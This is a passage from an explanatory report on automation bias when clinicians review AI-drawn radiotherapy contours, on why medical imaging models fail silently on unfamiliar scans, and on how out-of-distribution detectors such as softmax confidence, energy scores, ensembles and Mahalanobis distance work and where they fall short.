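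The remaining errors affected the dose, although the regions were small, typically 1.4% of the target. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the regions still left outside the consensus contours would have received an effective dose below 95% of the intended level, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. Larger margins make contour errors less harmful but expose more healthy tissue, and clinicians adjust the plan at each session so that they can use smaller margins.

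In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted cruder errors in contours from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated contouring and planning system. They deleted ten slices from one target and one side of another, then asked four medical physicists to approve the contours, telling them only that this was a usability test. The first physicist found one of the two errors. The researchers then fixed a software fault and restarted the test with five patients and only the missing-slices error, which nobody noticed.

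This result probably overstates how often such errors would reach a patient. The physicists were not used to judging targets, which is a physician's job, and they often saw the approval step as a way to move the plan forward. They also had to review the contours in a long PDF instead of their normal software. The experiment shows that an approval step does not guarantee a real check, but it is weak evidence of how often oncologists would miss the same errors.

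In the study by Court and colleagues, five physicists reviewed plans in their normal software. Two missed every wrong margin. The other three found them all but cleared only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct cases. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of affected targets did not help. People had entered these errors, so the study did not test trust in a model's contour, but it does show that errors of a few millimetres are hard to judge by eye.

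Reviewers would miss some errors even without automation. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study in which 45% of simulated plan errors went unnoticed at chart rounds, the meetings where physicians review each other's treatment plans. If researchers plant errors only in automated contours, they cannot separate the effect of automation bias from the errors reviewers would miss anyway. They would also need to plant the same errors in contours that reviewers believe a colleague drew.

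### Edited contours and contours drawn from scratch

Another approach is to compare an AI contour edited by a clinician with one the same clinician draws from scratch. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* with two oncologists, each with over 10 years' experience. The researchers compared the oncologists' contours of 25 patients with a reference agreed by three experts. The table gives the average Dice coefficient against that reference, with the first oncologist's result listed first.

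| Structure | AI alone | AI edited by each oncologist | Drawn from scratch by each oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.91 |

When the two oncologists edited the AI's prostate contours, they closed about two-thirds of the gap between those contours and their own. Both would have been more accurate if they had drawn the prostate themselves. For the bladder, which has a clearer boundary and which the AI outlined well, editing was at least as accurate as starting from scratch.

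The two oncologists' prostate contours also became more alike, with the Dice coefficient rising from 0.78 to 0.89, even though both sets were less accurate. Closer agreement, which researchers often present as a benefit of automated contouring, can simply mean that everyone stayed near the same starting contour. Some studies provide no way to tell whether agreement reflects a benefit or a shared starting point. For example, *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a 2026 systematic review, lists a prostate study in which two oncologists edited AI contours and the researchers measured their agreement without a consensus reference.

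Other comparisons favour editing automated contours over drawing from scratch. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, a 2023 study of cervical cancer, oncologists from outside hospitals matched the original manual contours better with automated contours than without them (average Dice 0.82 versus 0.76). Their median time fell from 82 minutes to 51. Some of the improvement in agreement may come from the oncologists adopting the original hospital's drawing conventions, if the model had learned them.

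*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool* (2022) looked for bias directly, using an older technique that adapts contours from previous patients. Four oncologists accepted 89 of 96 edited contours and 85 of 96 manual ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their yes-or-no judgements might not have revealed a shift of a few millimetres. Together, these studies suggest that the effect of editing depends on the quality of the starting contour and on how clearly the scan shows the boundary.

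### Accepted errors and contours that are good enough

A clinician who leaves a contour unedited may have missed an error, or may have decided that a small deviation would not affect treatment. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the second explanation, rather than automation bias, may account for their results. When they made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the clinic's dose goals. This gives their explanation only limited support, because a plan can meet its goals on an inaccurate contour while underdosing part of the real target.

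The same ambiguity affects records from routine practice. *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) charted how much five dosimetrists (specialists who prepare treatment plans) edited automated contours. Editing declined over time in 27 of 150 charts, which the researchers describe only as possible automation bias. In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues), a pilot study of more than 400 patients, four radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine use than staff had when the clinic first tested the software.

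After Doolan and colleagues presented their findings to the staff, one radiographer began editing much more, and the agreement between their final contours and the automated ones fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within 10 days (1 means no editing). The sudden change suggests that the earlier light editing was a habit rather than a response to better contours. Nobody compared the new edits with a reference, so they may not have been improvements.

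The bladder experiment is harder to explain as sensible tolerance, because Guberina and colleagues asked physicians to match the anatomy and the errors were large enough to affect the dose in some places. But the physicians had a time limit, averaging 10 minutes per case, which may have led them to stop early. To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need to plant errors with a known effect on dose and then ask reviewers whether they had noticed them.

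### Risk rankings and professional guidance

Radiotherapy teams also assess over-reliance through failure-mode analysis. They list what could go wrong, score each item for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Among the seven hazards that Nealon and colleagues selected for their 2023 tests, a failed automated target contour scored highest, at 5 × 9 × 6 = 270. They listed automation bias as one of its causes. *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025) rated the points where people interact with an automated workflow as riskier than its technical parts. Its main concerns were whether staff could judge the output on unfamiliar cases and whether they would lose their skills. These scores are expert opinion, and *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* acknowledges that they depend on the team's experience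 and biases.

British guidance makes the reviewer responsible for the result. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) requires a clinician to check every automated contour and correct it if necessary. The reviewer should examine each structure on every slice and in all three viewing planes, starting with the target and the organs closest to it. The College warns that automated contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which can make errors hard to see. It recommends checklists, peer review and protected time for checking, and advises clinicians to keep drawing some contours by hand to retain the skill.

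The guidance says that a contour needs editing only if the change would affect the treatment plan, so an unedited deviation is not always a lapse. Reviewers must therefore judge both where the boundary is and whether an error there matters, and the software saves time only if they can do this faster than drawing the contour themselves. In interviews reported in HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool*, staff at five English cancer centres said that they kept expert control while the software did the routine drawing. The experiments give reason to doubt that clinicians who feel in control reliably correct the errors.

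The College also asks departments to allow more time for cases that the software is known to handle poorly, such as patients with metal implants or unusual anatomy. It recommends testing a system on at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol before use, but acknowledges that rare failures are hard to find this way. If a model fails on one patient in 100, a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no failures.

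## Which scans make imaging models fail without warning?

Imaging models often fail on scans unlike those they were trained on, such as a scan of a patient with a stent or a mammogram from a machine with new software. A hospital that tests a model on 20 local patients may not come across such a scan before adopting the model. However, models read some unusual scans correctly and also get some ordinary ones wrong.

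### Why models are confident about unfamiliar scans

A segmentation model classifies each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A liver model calculates one score for "liver" and another for "background", then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual formula, called softmax, depends only on the gap between the scores. If *g* is the liver score minus the background score:

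Probability of liver = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

A gap of 2 between the two scores gives a probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The model has no output for "neither", and the formula does not measure whether the voxel resembles anything in the training set. Training adjusts the model until the gap is wide and in the right direction on the training scans, but it does not control the gap on other scans. Suppose an unfamiliar object doubles both scores, from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2. The model's confidence that the object is liver rises from 88% to 98%, although the training set contained no such object.

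The display can hide any uncertainty in the model's output. Software usually draws the contour where the probability crosses 50%, so the clinician sees the same crisp line whether the model assigned the tissue inside it a probability of 51% or 99%.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), distinguishes two reasons a model may be uncertain. The scan itself may be ambiguous, for example because two tissues look alike, in which case more training data would not help. Or the model may have been trained on few or no scans of that kind. Many methods for estimating uncertainty learn only from in-distribution scans, so they do not explicitly account for the second reason.

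### Scanners, software and protocols

An imaging model receives only pixel values, which depend partly on the scanner's software. At one breast screening site, an AI tool's recall rate (the share of mammograms it flagged for further tests) tripled to nearly half after a routine upgrade to the mammography system, although the AI itself had not changed. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) attributes the jump to differences in contrast and image processing. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the recall rate back to the expected level, and the tool's sensitivity stayed high. This suggests that the model could still tell suspicious mammograms from normal ones, but that its scores had shifted upwards.

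Staff noticed the problem because the total was implausible. A radiologist reading a single mammogram would have had no sign that the score behind a mark was inflated. A downward shift in scores might have been harder to notice, because the tool would have flagged fewer women and some of the cancers it missed would have been found only months or years later.

Google's mammography AI also needed a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). Researchers first tested the system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the data had shifted and the original threshold no longer suited the new cases.

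An update to the AI can change results even when the scans stay the same. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that ran the old and new versions of a lung nodule measurement tool on the same CT scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and at least one of them must have been wrong each time. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up. The range of scans a model can handle therefore depends on its version.

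A change in acquisition protocol, meaning how staff take the scan, can also make a model fail. In a standard chest X-ray the beam passes from back to front, but staff may send it from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. The heart then lies farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow, so a model trained only on standard views could mistake a normal heart for an enlarged one. Hong and colleagues list this change of view as a source of shift.

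### Artefacts, implants and unseen disease

An artefact is a feature of the image that does not correspond to the patient's anatomy, such as streaks around metal or blurring from movement. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023) gives severe artefacts, changes after surgery and foreign bodies as examples of features that may appear in hospital scans but not in a model's training data.

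An artefact does not always cause a failure. In one test by Woodland and colleagues, a model contoured 13 of 27 liver MRI scans with a Dice coefficient of at least 0.95. The researchers also used the model's internal representation of the images to measure how far each scan lay from the average training scan. Only one of the 13 well-contoured scans fell outside the typical range, and it contained a motion artefact.

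The liver CT model by Anderson and colleagues failed on two scans, probably because its training set included no patients with ascites or a stent. Ascites puts fluid against the liver where the training scans would have shown fat or other organs, and a metal stent is much brighter on CT than any soft tissue. Two scans are too few to prove that the fluid and the stent caused the failures, which would require comparing many patients with and without them. A clinician would have had good reason to trust the model, since reviewers preferred most of its contours to hand-drawn ones.

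Developers can add such cases to the training set once they know about them. Woodland and colleagues tested a later liver CT model trained on 2,840 scans, including some with stents, ablation needles and surgical clips. Its average Dice coefficient was 0.97. This works less well for rare problems, because developers may not learn of them until a model has failed on a patient.

### Children and AI designed for adults

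Children differ from adults in anatomy and in the diseases they get. In a 2022 memo, *Triage Algorithms for Medical Imaging Pose a Safety Risk to Children*, the American College of Radiology (ACR) warned about AI that moves scans with urgent findings to the top of a radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared all such tools for adults only. The ACR called them an immediate threat to children in hospitals where staff read adults' and children's scans together.

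The memo's example concerns a tool that detects bleeding in or around the brain. The Royal College of Radiologists says the warning is about a tool that missed such a haemorrhage in a child. However, the ACR presents the example as a "case scenario", and a blog post by the chair of its paediatric AI group, *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022), suggests a different kind of failure. Sammer had heard of hospitals that ran the AI only on adults. In at least a couple of instances, staff took the lack of a flag on a child's scan to mean that the AI had found nothing, when it had never analysed the scan.

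In those instances staff over-relied on a model that had made no error. An OOD detector running alongside the model would not have received the scan either, so it would not have helped, but a notice that the AI had not analysed the scan might have helped.

The Royal College gives a similar example, in which a radiographer notices a haemorrhage on a child's scan but does not report it, assuming that the AI will move the scan up the list. The tool is not approved for children, and the radiologist's report comes several hours late. The College calls this case study both hypothetical and an anonymised clinical example, so it is not good evidence that such an incident took place.

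Models trained on adult scans can also give wrong results on children's scans. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart using four collections of adult chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy children. Among children under 11, false positives were more common in younger children (correlation −0.93). Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adults' did not solve the problem, so the cause was probably anatomical. A healthy infant's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's.

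Adult models can perform much better on older children's scans than on younger children's. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of a haemorrhage detector that the FDA had cleared for adults. On 1,996 head CT scans of patients aged six to 17, the detector had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 94.7%. The study left out younger children. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* cites a 2026 review that found adult models performed worse on children, particularly those under two. The article also mentions an adult-trained system whose sensitivity for tuberculosis on children's chest X-rays was as low as 19%.

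Hospitals have few alternatives designed for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) found that only 4.4% of the AI devices marketed in the United States were labeled specifically for patients under 18.

### Do models trained on very large collections still fail silently?

Narrow training sets are part of the problem, so a natural remedy is to train the model on many more scans. Expert contours are expensive, but developers can pretrain a model on scans that have no contours. In one method, they hide parts of each scan and train the model to fill them in. After pretraining, they fine-tune the model on a smaller set of scans with contours.

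In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) pretrained a model on 10,432 CT scans and fine-tuned it on 317 to outline lung tumours. The 317 scans all came from one manufacturer's scanners and from patients given contrast dye. They then tested the model on 140 other lung cancer scans. Its accuracy changed little with the make of scanner, the use of dye or the filter used to sharpen or smooth the image. The study mainly compared kinds of pretraining, so it is unclear how well a model with no pretraining would have done.

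The model was much less reliable when the scan did not suit its task. The researchers ran it on 1,916 scans from four other collections, which covered blood clots in the lungs, patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, kidney cancer and healthy abdomens. The model marked at least one supposed lung tumour on almost 90% of them. Similar errors could occur in a hospital, because image archives sometimes send scans of other body parts to lung software by mistake.

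The model's scores gave some warning of these failures. Inside the regions it marked as tumour, its average score was 2.63 on the lung cancer scans but between 1.08 and 1.42 on the four other collections. However, the ranges overlapped heavily. Scores ran from 0.12 to 4.33 on the lung cancer scans and from 0.09 to 3.67 on the scans with blood clots, so a score of 2 could come from either.

Pretraining therefore did not prevent confident mistakes in this study, which is strong evidence that pretraining on a large collection does not guarantee against them. However, the study covered only one task, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left out newer models that outline whatever a user points to, because those need a person to mark the target. Such models may fail in different ways.

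### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

How much a case differs from the training data predicts model failure to some extent, and not only in imaging. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that models predicting intensive care outcomes and the risk of falls did worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) patients. But the link is loose enough that it matters whether a researcher uses "out-of-distribution" to mean cases that differ from the training data or cases on which the model fails.

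Hong and colleagues define an OOD scan as one that differs from the training data. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar scan, for instance because two classes look alike, but they do not count such a scan as OOD. Woodland and colleagues instead define an OOD scan as one on which the model fails.

The table sorts 1,000 scans both ways. The counts are invented, but the examples come from the cases above and from the Royal College's guidance, which mentions nodule detectors that miss nodules beside the mediastinum, the central part of the chest.

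| | Model handles the scan well | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 900 scans, such as a typical adult liver | 20 scans, such as a chest CT with a nodule beside the mediastinum |
| Different from the training data | 60 scans, such as a ten-year-old's head CT read by an adult model | 20 scans, such as a liver surrounded by fluid |

Eighty of these scans are out-of-distribution (OOD) if the term means unlike the training data, and 40 are OOD if it means that the model fails on them. Only 20 meet both definitions. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar scan and no others would miss half of the failures and raise 60 false alarms.

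Woodland and colleagues found that most of the liver MRI scans the model contoured poorly lay outside the typical range of the training data, but some did not. Two of their detectors rated six scans of one patient as very unfamiliar. This patient had a large liver tumour and was missing parts of the liver. The quality of the model's contours on those scans varied widely.

Defining OOD by failure also has a drawback, because the label then depends on the model and the standard of quality. With a Dice cut-off of 0.95, 349 of 352 MRI scans were OOD for one liver model, but only 22 of 248 CT scans were OOD for another. The MRI scans were not unusual, since the researchers had included only scans that showed the whole liver with a visible boundary, from patients with no previous liver surgery. But the MRI model's average Dice was 0.90, below the cut-off, while the CT model's was 0.97.

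Changing the cut-off can have an even clearer effect on how many scans count as OOD. For the other model that contoured the same 352 MRI scans, seven scans were OOD at its cut-off of 0.80, but 351 would have been at 0.95.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan take a position between the two. They count a scan as OOD if it shows a different disease or part of the body, but they want the model to work despite ordinary variation in scanners and settings. They argue that detectors that flag any deviation from the training data are too sensitive for practical use.

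Defining OOD by difference from the training data is useful for setting limits before anyone uses a model. A developer can exclude children or abdominal scans without knowing how the model would perform on each scan, and a hospital can enforce the limit without a correct contour. Defining OOD by model failure is better for evaluating warnings meant to counter automation bias, but it requires a reference contour for every test scan and a cut-off that suits the clinical use. A new patient's scan has no reference contour, so detection has to rely on indirect signs of failure, such as an unfamiliar scan or high model uncertainty.

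## How does a detector recognise an unfamiliar scan?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors compute a scan's OOD score from different measurements. Some use the model's confidence in its own output, and some compare several outputs for the same scan. Others measure how far the scan lies from the training scans, or use an extra model that has learned what those scans look like. Each relies on an assumption about how the scans that cause failures differ from the rest.

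Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that a detector only has to rank scans correctly, with worse contours getting more suspicious scores, rather than estimate how good each contour is. Developers can set the threshold without any failed scans. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) chose theirs in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* so that most in-distribution images would pass. If 950 of 1,000 in-distribution scans score below 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. Sensitivity at that threshold still depends on how the failed scans score.

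### Confidence in the output

The simplest detector uses the softmax probabilities that a segmentation model already calculates for each voxel from its raw scores, or logits. For any number of labels, with logits *z*, the formula is:

Probability of label *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) ÷ Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

The sum covers all the labels. With logits of 2 for liver and 0 for background, the probability of liver is 0.88. This is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the model assigns to any label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar images.

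A segmentation model produces millions of these values per scan. Woodland and colleagues averaged them over the whole image in their 2024 study and subtracted the result from 1:

OOD score = 1 − average maximum probability

A scan in which every voxel had logits of 2 and 0 would score 0.12. The method assumes that confidence falls on scans the model cannot handle, but an unfamiliar object can widen the gap between the logits and so raise confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves called the probability "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". An average confidence of 0.95 means little on its own, but it is useful if failed scans usually average 0.90.

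Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it as a remedy for overconfidence. They found that the networks of the time were less well calibrated than older ones, although more accurate. One reason is that a network that already labels almost all its training examples correctly can keep improving its training score by becoming more confident. Their remedy divides every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

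Probability of label *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

At a temperature of 2, logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the probability of liver falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The highest logit is still the highest, so the contour does not change. Guo and colleagues choose the *T* that best fits the correct answers on held-out examples. They assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as those examples. An unfamiliar scan breaks this assumption, so a model can be well calibrated on ordinary scans and still overconfident on the unfamiliar one.

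With only two labels, temperature can change which of two scans has the higher average confidence, but not which of two voxels has the higher confidence. Voxels with logit gaps of 4 and 8 have confidences of 0.982 and 0.9997 at a temperature of 1, and 0.73 and 0.88 at a temperature of 4. A high temperature therefore gives more weight to differences between voxels that the model labels with near certainty. Woodland and colleagues tried temperatures from 2 to 1,000 on four liver models, and for three of them even the best temperature made detection worse.

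Liu and colleagues replaced the probability with a quantity they call energy, which also reflects how large the logits are:

Energy = −*T* × log Σ e^(*zᵢ*/*T*)

The logarithm is the natural one, and higher energy means a less familiar image. (The 2024 paper by Woodland and colleagues prints this formula without the exponential, presumably by mistake, since the logits could then add up to a negative number, which has no logarithm.) At a temperature of 1, logits of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.13, while logits of 6 and 4 give −6.13. Softmax gives 0.88 in both cases. The two measures are closely related:

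log(maximum softmax probability) = energy + largest logit

Adding the largest logit cancels out the overall size of the logits, which energy keeps. Training tends to lower the energy of training examples, so Liu and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to have higher energy. Their example is a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave its answer a probability of 1.0 for one such photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which it had no label for. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

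The energy score fails when an unfamiliar object produces large logits. If an implant doubles a voxel's logits from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the energy falls from −3.13 to −6.02, so the voxel looks more familiar, as it does under softmax.

Confidence is also a poor guide when the model's task is narrow. In *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) trained models to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on one type of brain MRI. On another type, the contours had an average Dice of 0.00, yet confidence separated these scans from ordinary ones no better than guessing. Such a model can label nearly every voxel as background with high confidence without interpreting the anatomy. The researchers also trained versions that labelled six brain regions as well as the lesions. These models had to account for the whole image,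 and their confidence was much better at distinguishing unfamiliar scans. This approach requires retraining the model with anatomical labels for every training scan.

All of these scores take little computation, but a hospital cannot calculate them from a contour alone. The maximum softmax probability requires the probabilities for each voxel. These are also enough for temperature scaling, because they determine the gaps between logits. Energy requires the logits themselves.

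### Disagreement between predictions

Another approach is to obtain several predictions for the same scan and measure how much they differ. The assumption is that training determines the model's behaviour on familiar scans but leaves it partly to chance on unfamiliar ones, so slightly different models will disagree about an unfamiliar scan.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani showed how to get different predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same scan through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. Gal and Ghahramani derived this as an approximation to Bayesian inference,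 which would consider every plausible version of the network and weight each by how well it fits the training data.

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty. The networks usually share a design and training data but start from different random values, so training leads each one to a different solution.

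Either method gives several probabilities for each voxel. Woodland and colleagues used five dropout runs or five ensemble members and calculated the standard deviation at each voxel:

Disagreement = √[(1/*M*) × Σ (*pₘ* − *p̄*)²]

Here *M* is the number of predictions, *pₘ* is the probability of liver in prediction *m*, and *p̄* is their average. If the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.32. If all five are 0.5, the disagreement is zero, even though every prediction is as uncertain as possible. Standard deviation therefore does not measure uncertainty that the predictions share, such as doubt about a faint boundary.

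Entropy is another common measure. For two labels, where *p* is the average probability of one of them, it is:

Entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of the average prediction runs from 0, when the average is certain, to 1, when it is 0.5. Both sets of five predictions above have an entropy of 1, so entropy does not show whether the predictions disagree or are all unsure.

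### From millions of voxels to one score

The detector still has to turn a map of each voxel's uncertainty into one score for the scan. Averaging across voxels tends to give larger organs higher uncertainty scores, because models are often slightly uncertain along an organ's boundary and a larger organ has more boundary.

Suppose two scans of 10 million voxels each contain one round organ, with a radius of 40 voxels in the first scan and 60 in the second. Disagreement is 0.2 in a layer one voxel thick around each organ and zero elsewhere. The average disagreement is then 0.0004 for the first scan and 0.0009 for the second, although the model outlined both organs equally well. If the model also marks 5,000 voxels of the wrong tissue beside the smaller organ, with a disagreement of 0.4, the first scan's average rises only to 0.0006, which is still lower than the average for the scan without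 the error.

Zenk and colleagues tested several alternatives. One ignores a band four voxels wide around the boundary and averages the rest. Another slides a window of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels across the scan and takes the score of the most uncertain window, so that the rest of the scan cannot dilute a local failure. They also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the Dice coefficient from five features: the average confidence inside the contour, outside it and along its boundary, the size of the outlined region, and the number of separate pieces. A liver contour in several pieces is suspicious even if the segmentation model is confident in all of them. Training the random forest requires examples of both good and bad contours.

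*Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024), a study of heart MRI, instead uses entropy to estimate what the Dice coefficient would be. It treats uncertain voxels inside the contour as partly wrong and uncertain voxels outside it as partly missed:

Estimated Dice = 2 × *TF* ÷ (2 × *TF* + *FF* + *FB*)

*TF* (true foreground) is the sum of 1 minus the entropy over the voxels inside the contour. *FF* (false foreground) is the sum of the entropy inside the contour, and *FB* (false background) is the sum of the entropy outside it. If a contour contains 1,000 voxels with an average entropy of 0.1, *TF* is 900 and *FF* is 100. If the entropy outside adds up to 150, the estimated Dice is (2 × 900) ÷ (2 × 900 + 100 + 150), or 0.88. Adding background voxels with zero entropy does not change this estimate, but it would lower the average entropy of the scan.

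A simpler option is to skip the voxel map and compare the finished contours. Pairwise Dice is the average Dice coefficient between every pair of predictions:

Pairwise Dice = sum of Dice over all pairs ÷ [*M*(*M* − 1)/2]

Five contours form 10 pairs. The OOD score is 1 minus the average overlap across those pairs, so contours that overlap poorly give a high score. Zenk and colleagues found this method the most consistent of those they compared. It requires only contours, so someone could apply it to a closed commercial product by comparing the product's contours with those from other models.

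Comparing predictions cannot reveal an error that they all share. In one kidney scan that Zenk and colleagues examined, all the networks in an ensemble marked the same wrong tissue outside the kidneys, including a supposed extra kidney. Their agreement made the contour look reliable. Networks with the same design and training data can easily learn the same mistake. The method worked better on prostate scans taken with an endorectal coil, a device placed in the rectum, which none of the training scans had used. Predictions for those scans often varied, so the failures could still be detected.

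These methods take more computation than a confidence score. An ensemble of five networks needs five rounds of training and five runs for each new scan. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but Lambert and colleagues ran it 20 times per scan. Hong and colleagues class the method as reusing an existing model, which is correct if the model already has dropout layers. However, Woodland and colleagues had to train a new liver model with dropout, and Zenk and colleagues caution that adding the layers can make the contours worse.

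### Distance from the training scans

A detector can also use a model's internal values, before the model produces an output. Many segmentation models have an encoder, which condenses the scan into a set of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a contour. The features pass from the encoder to the decoder at a point called the bottleneck. If a new scan's features are far from those of the training scans, the detector treats the scan as unfamiliar. This assumes that the features capture whatever makes the scan unusual, and that unusual features lead to poor contours.

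An ordinary ruler would treat every feature alike, but some vary much more than others among the training scans. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of features for the new scan and *μ* is their average over the training scans. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose there are two unrelated features, both with an average of 0, and their variances are 4 and 1. The formula becomes:

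*D*² = *x₁*² ÷ 4 + *x₂*² ÷ 1

A scan at (4, 0) has a distance of 2, and a scan at (0, 3) has a distance of 3. The second scan is closer to the average in a straight line but more unusual, because the training scans rarely vary that much in the second feature.

The covariance matrix also lets the detector catch unusual combinations of features. Suppose that two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise together. Scans at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. Each value in the second scan is unremarkable alone, but a high value of one feature very rarely occurs with a low value of the other.

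According to Woodland and colleagues, Lee and colleagues first used this distance for OOD detection in 2018, with image classifiers, and González and colleagues applied it to segmentation in 2021. Segmentation models have far more features than classifiers. The liver model in Woodland and colleagues' 2023 study produced 768 features at each point of an 8 × 4 × 4 grid, or 98,304 numbers per scan. The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of these numbers, nearly 10 billion in total. Inverting it took about 72 minutes, and the inverse took up 75.5 gigabytes.

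### Why distances fail when there are too many features

The resulting distances were almost useless, so more computing power would not have solved the problem. The average was about 1,200 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for new scans that the model contoured well and 1.52 billion for those it contoured badly. All the new scans were rated extremely unfamiliar, and the difference between the well-contoured and badly contoured ones was small compared with the variation within each group.

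The values are probably enormous because there were only 337 training scans. A set of 337 points can vary in at most 336 directions around their average, so the training data contained no information about variation in the other 97,968 directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so where the estimated variance is close to zero, even a tiny difference produces a huge distance. A covariance matrix estimated from so few scans has no inverse, and a computer can return one only because of rounding or a mathematical workaround.

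Even with plenty of data, distances would become less useful as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and follow a bell curve, the squared distance *D*² for an ordinary scan averages *d*, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Suppose one feature of a new scan is abnormal by five standard deviations, which adds about 25 to *D*². With two features, the ordinary average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the abnormality is obvious. With 98,304 features, the average is 98,304 and the standard deviation is 443, so an extra 25 can't be distinguished from normal variation. Real features are not independent, which lessens the effect.

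Researchers therefore reduce the number of features first. Average pooling replaces neighbouring values with their mean. Averaging over each 4 × 4 layer of the liver model's grid would leave 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers. Average pooling is simple but blurs local abnormalities. If one of 16 neighbouring values rises from 0 to 8 and the rest stay at 0, the average rises by only 0.5.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training scans vary most and describes each scan by its position along those directions:

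*y* = *W*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*)

Each column of *W* is one of the directions, called components, and *y* is the shortened list of features. In 2023, Woodland and colleagues reduced each scan to as few as two numbers, which gives a covariance matrix with four entries. In their 2024 study, PCA with 256 components cut the time to score 27 test scans from about 2.6 hours to three seconds, and it separated good from failed scans far better than the raw features did.

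PCA can also remove the information that shows a scan is unusual. In the example with correlated features, the main direction of variation runs through (1, 1) and accounts for 95% of the variance. If the detector keeps only that component, the scan at (2, −2) ends up exactly at the average, because PCA has discarded the direction in which the scan departed from the pattern in the training data. Woodland and colleagues similarly warn that a few components may suit a large organ such as the liver but lose information about small structures such as tumours.

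The study also tested UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring scans close together on a simplified map. UMAP can capture curved patterns that PCA cannot, but its results vary from run to run. It worked better than PCA for the CT model and worse for the MRI models, so both methods need to be tested on each model.

### Nearest neighbours

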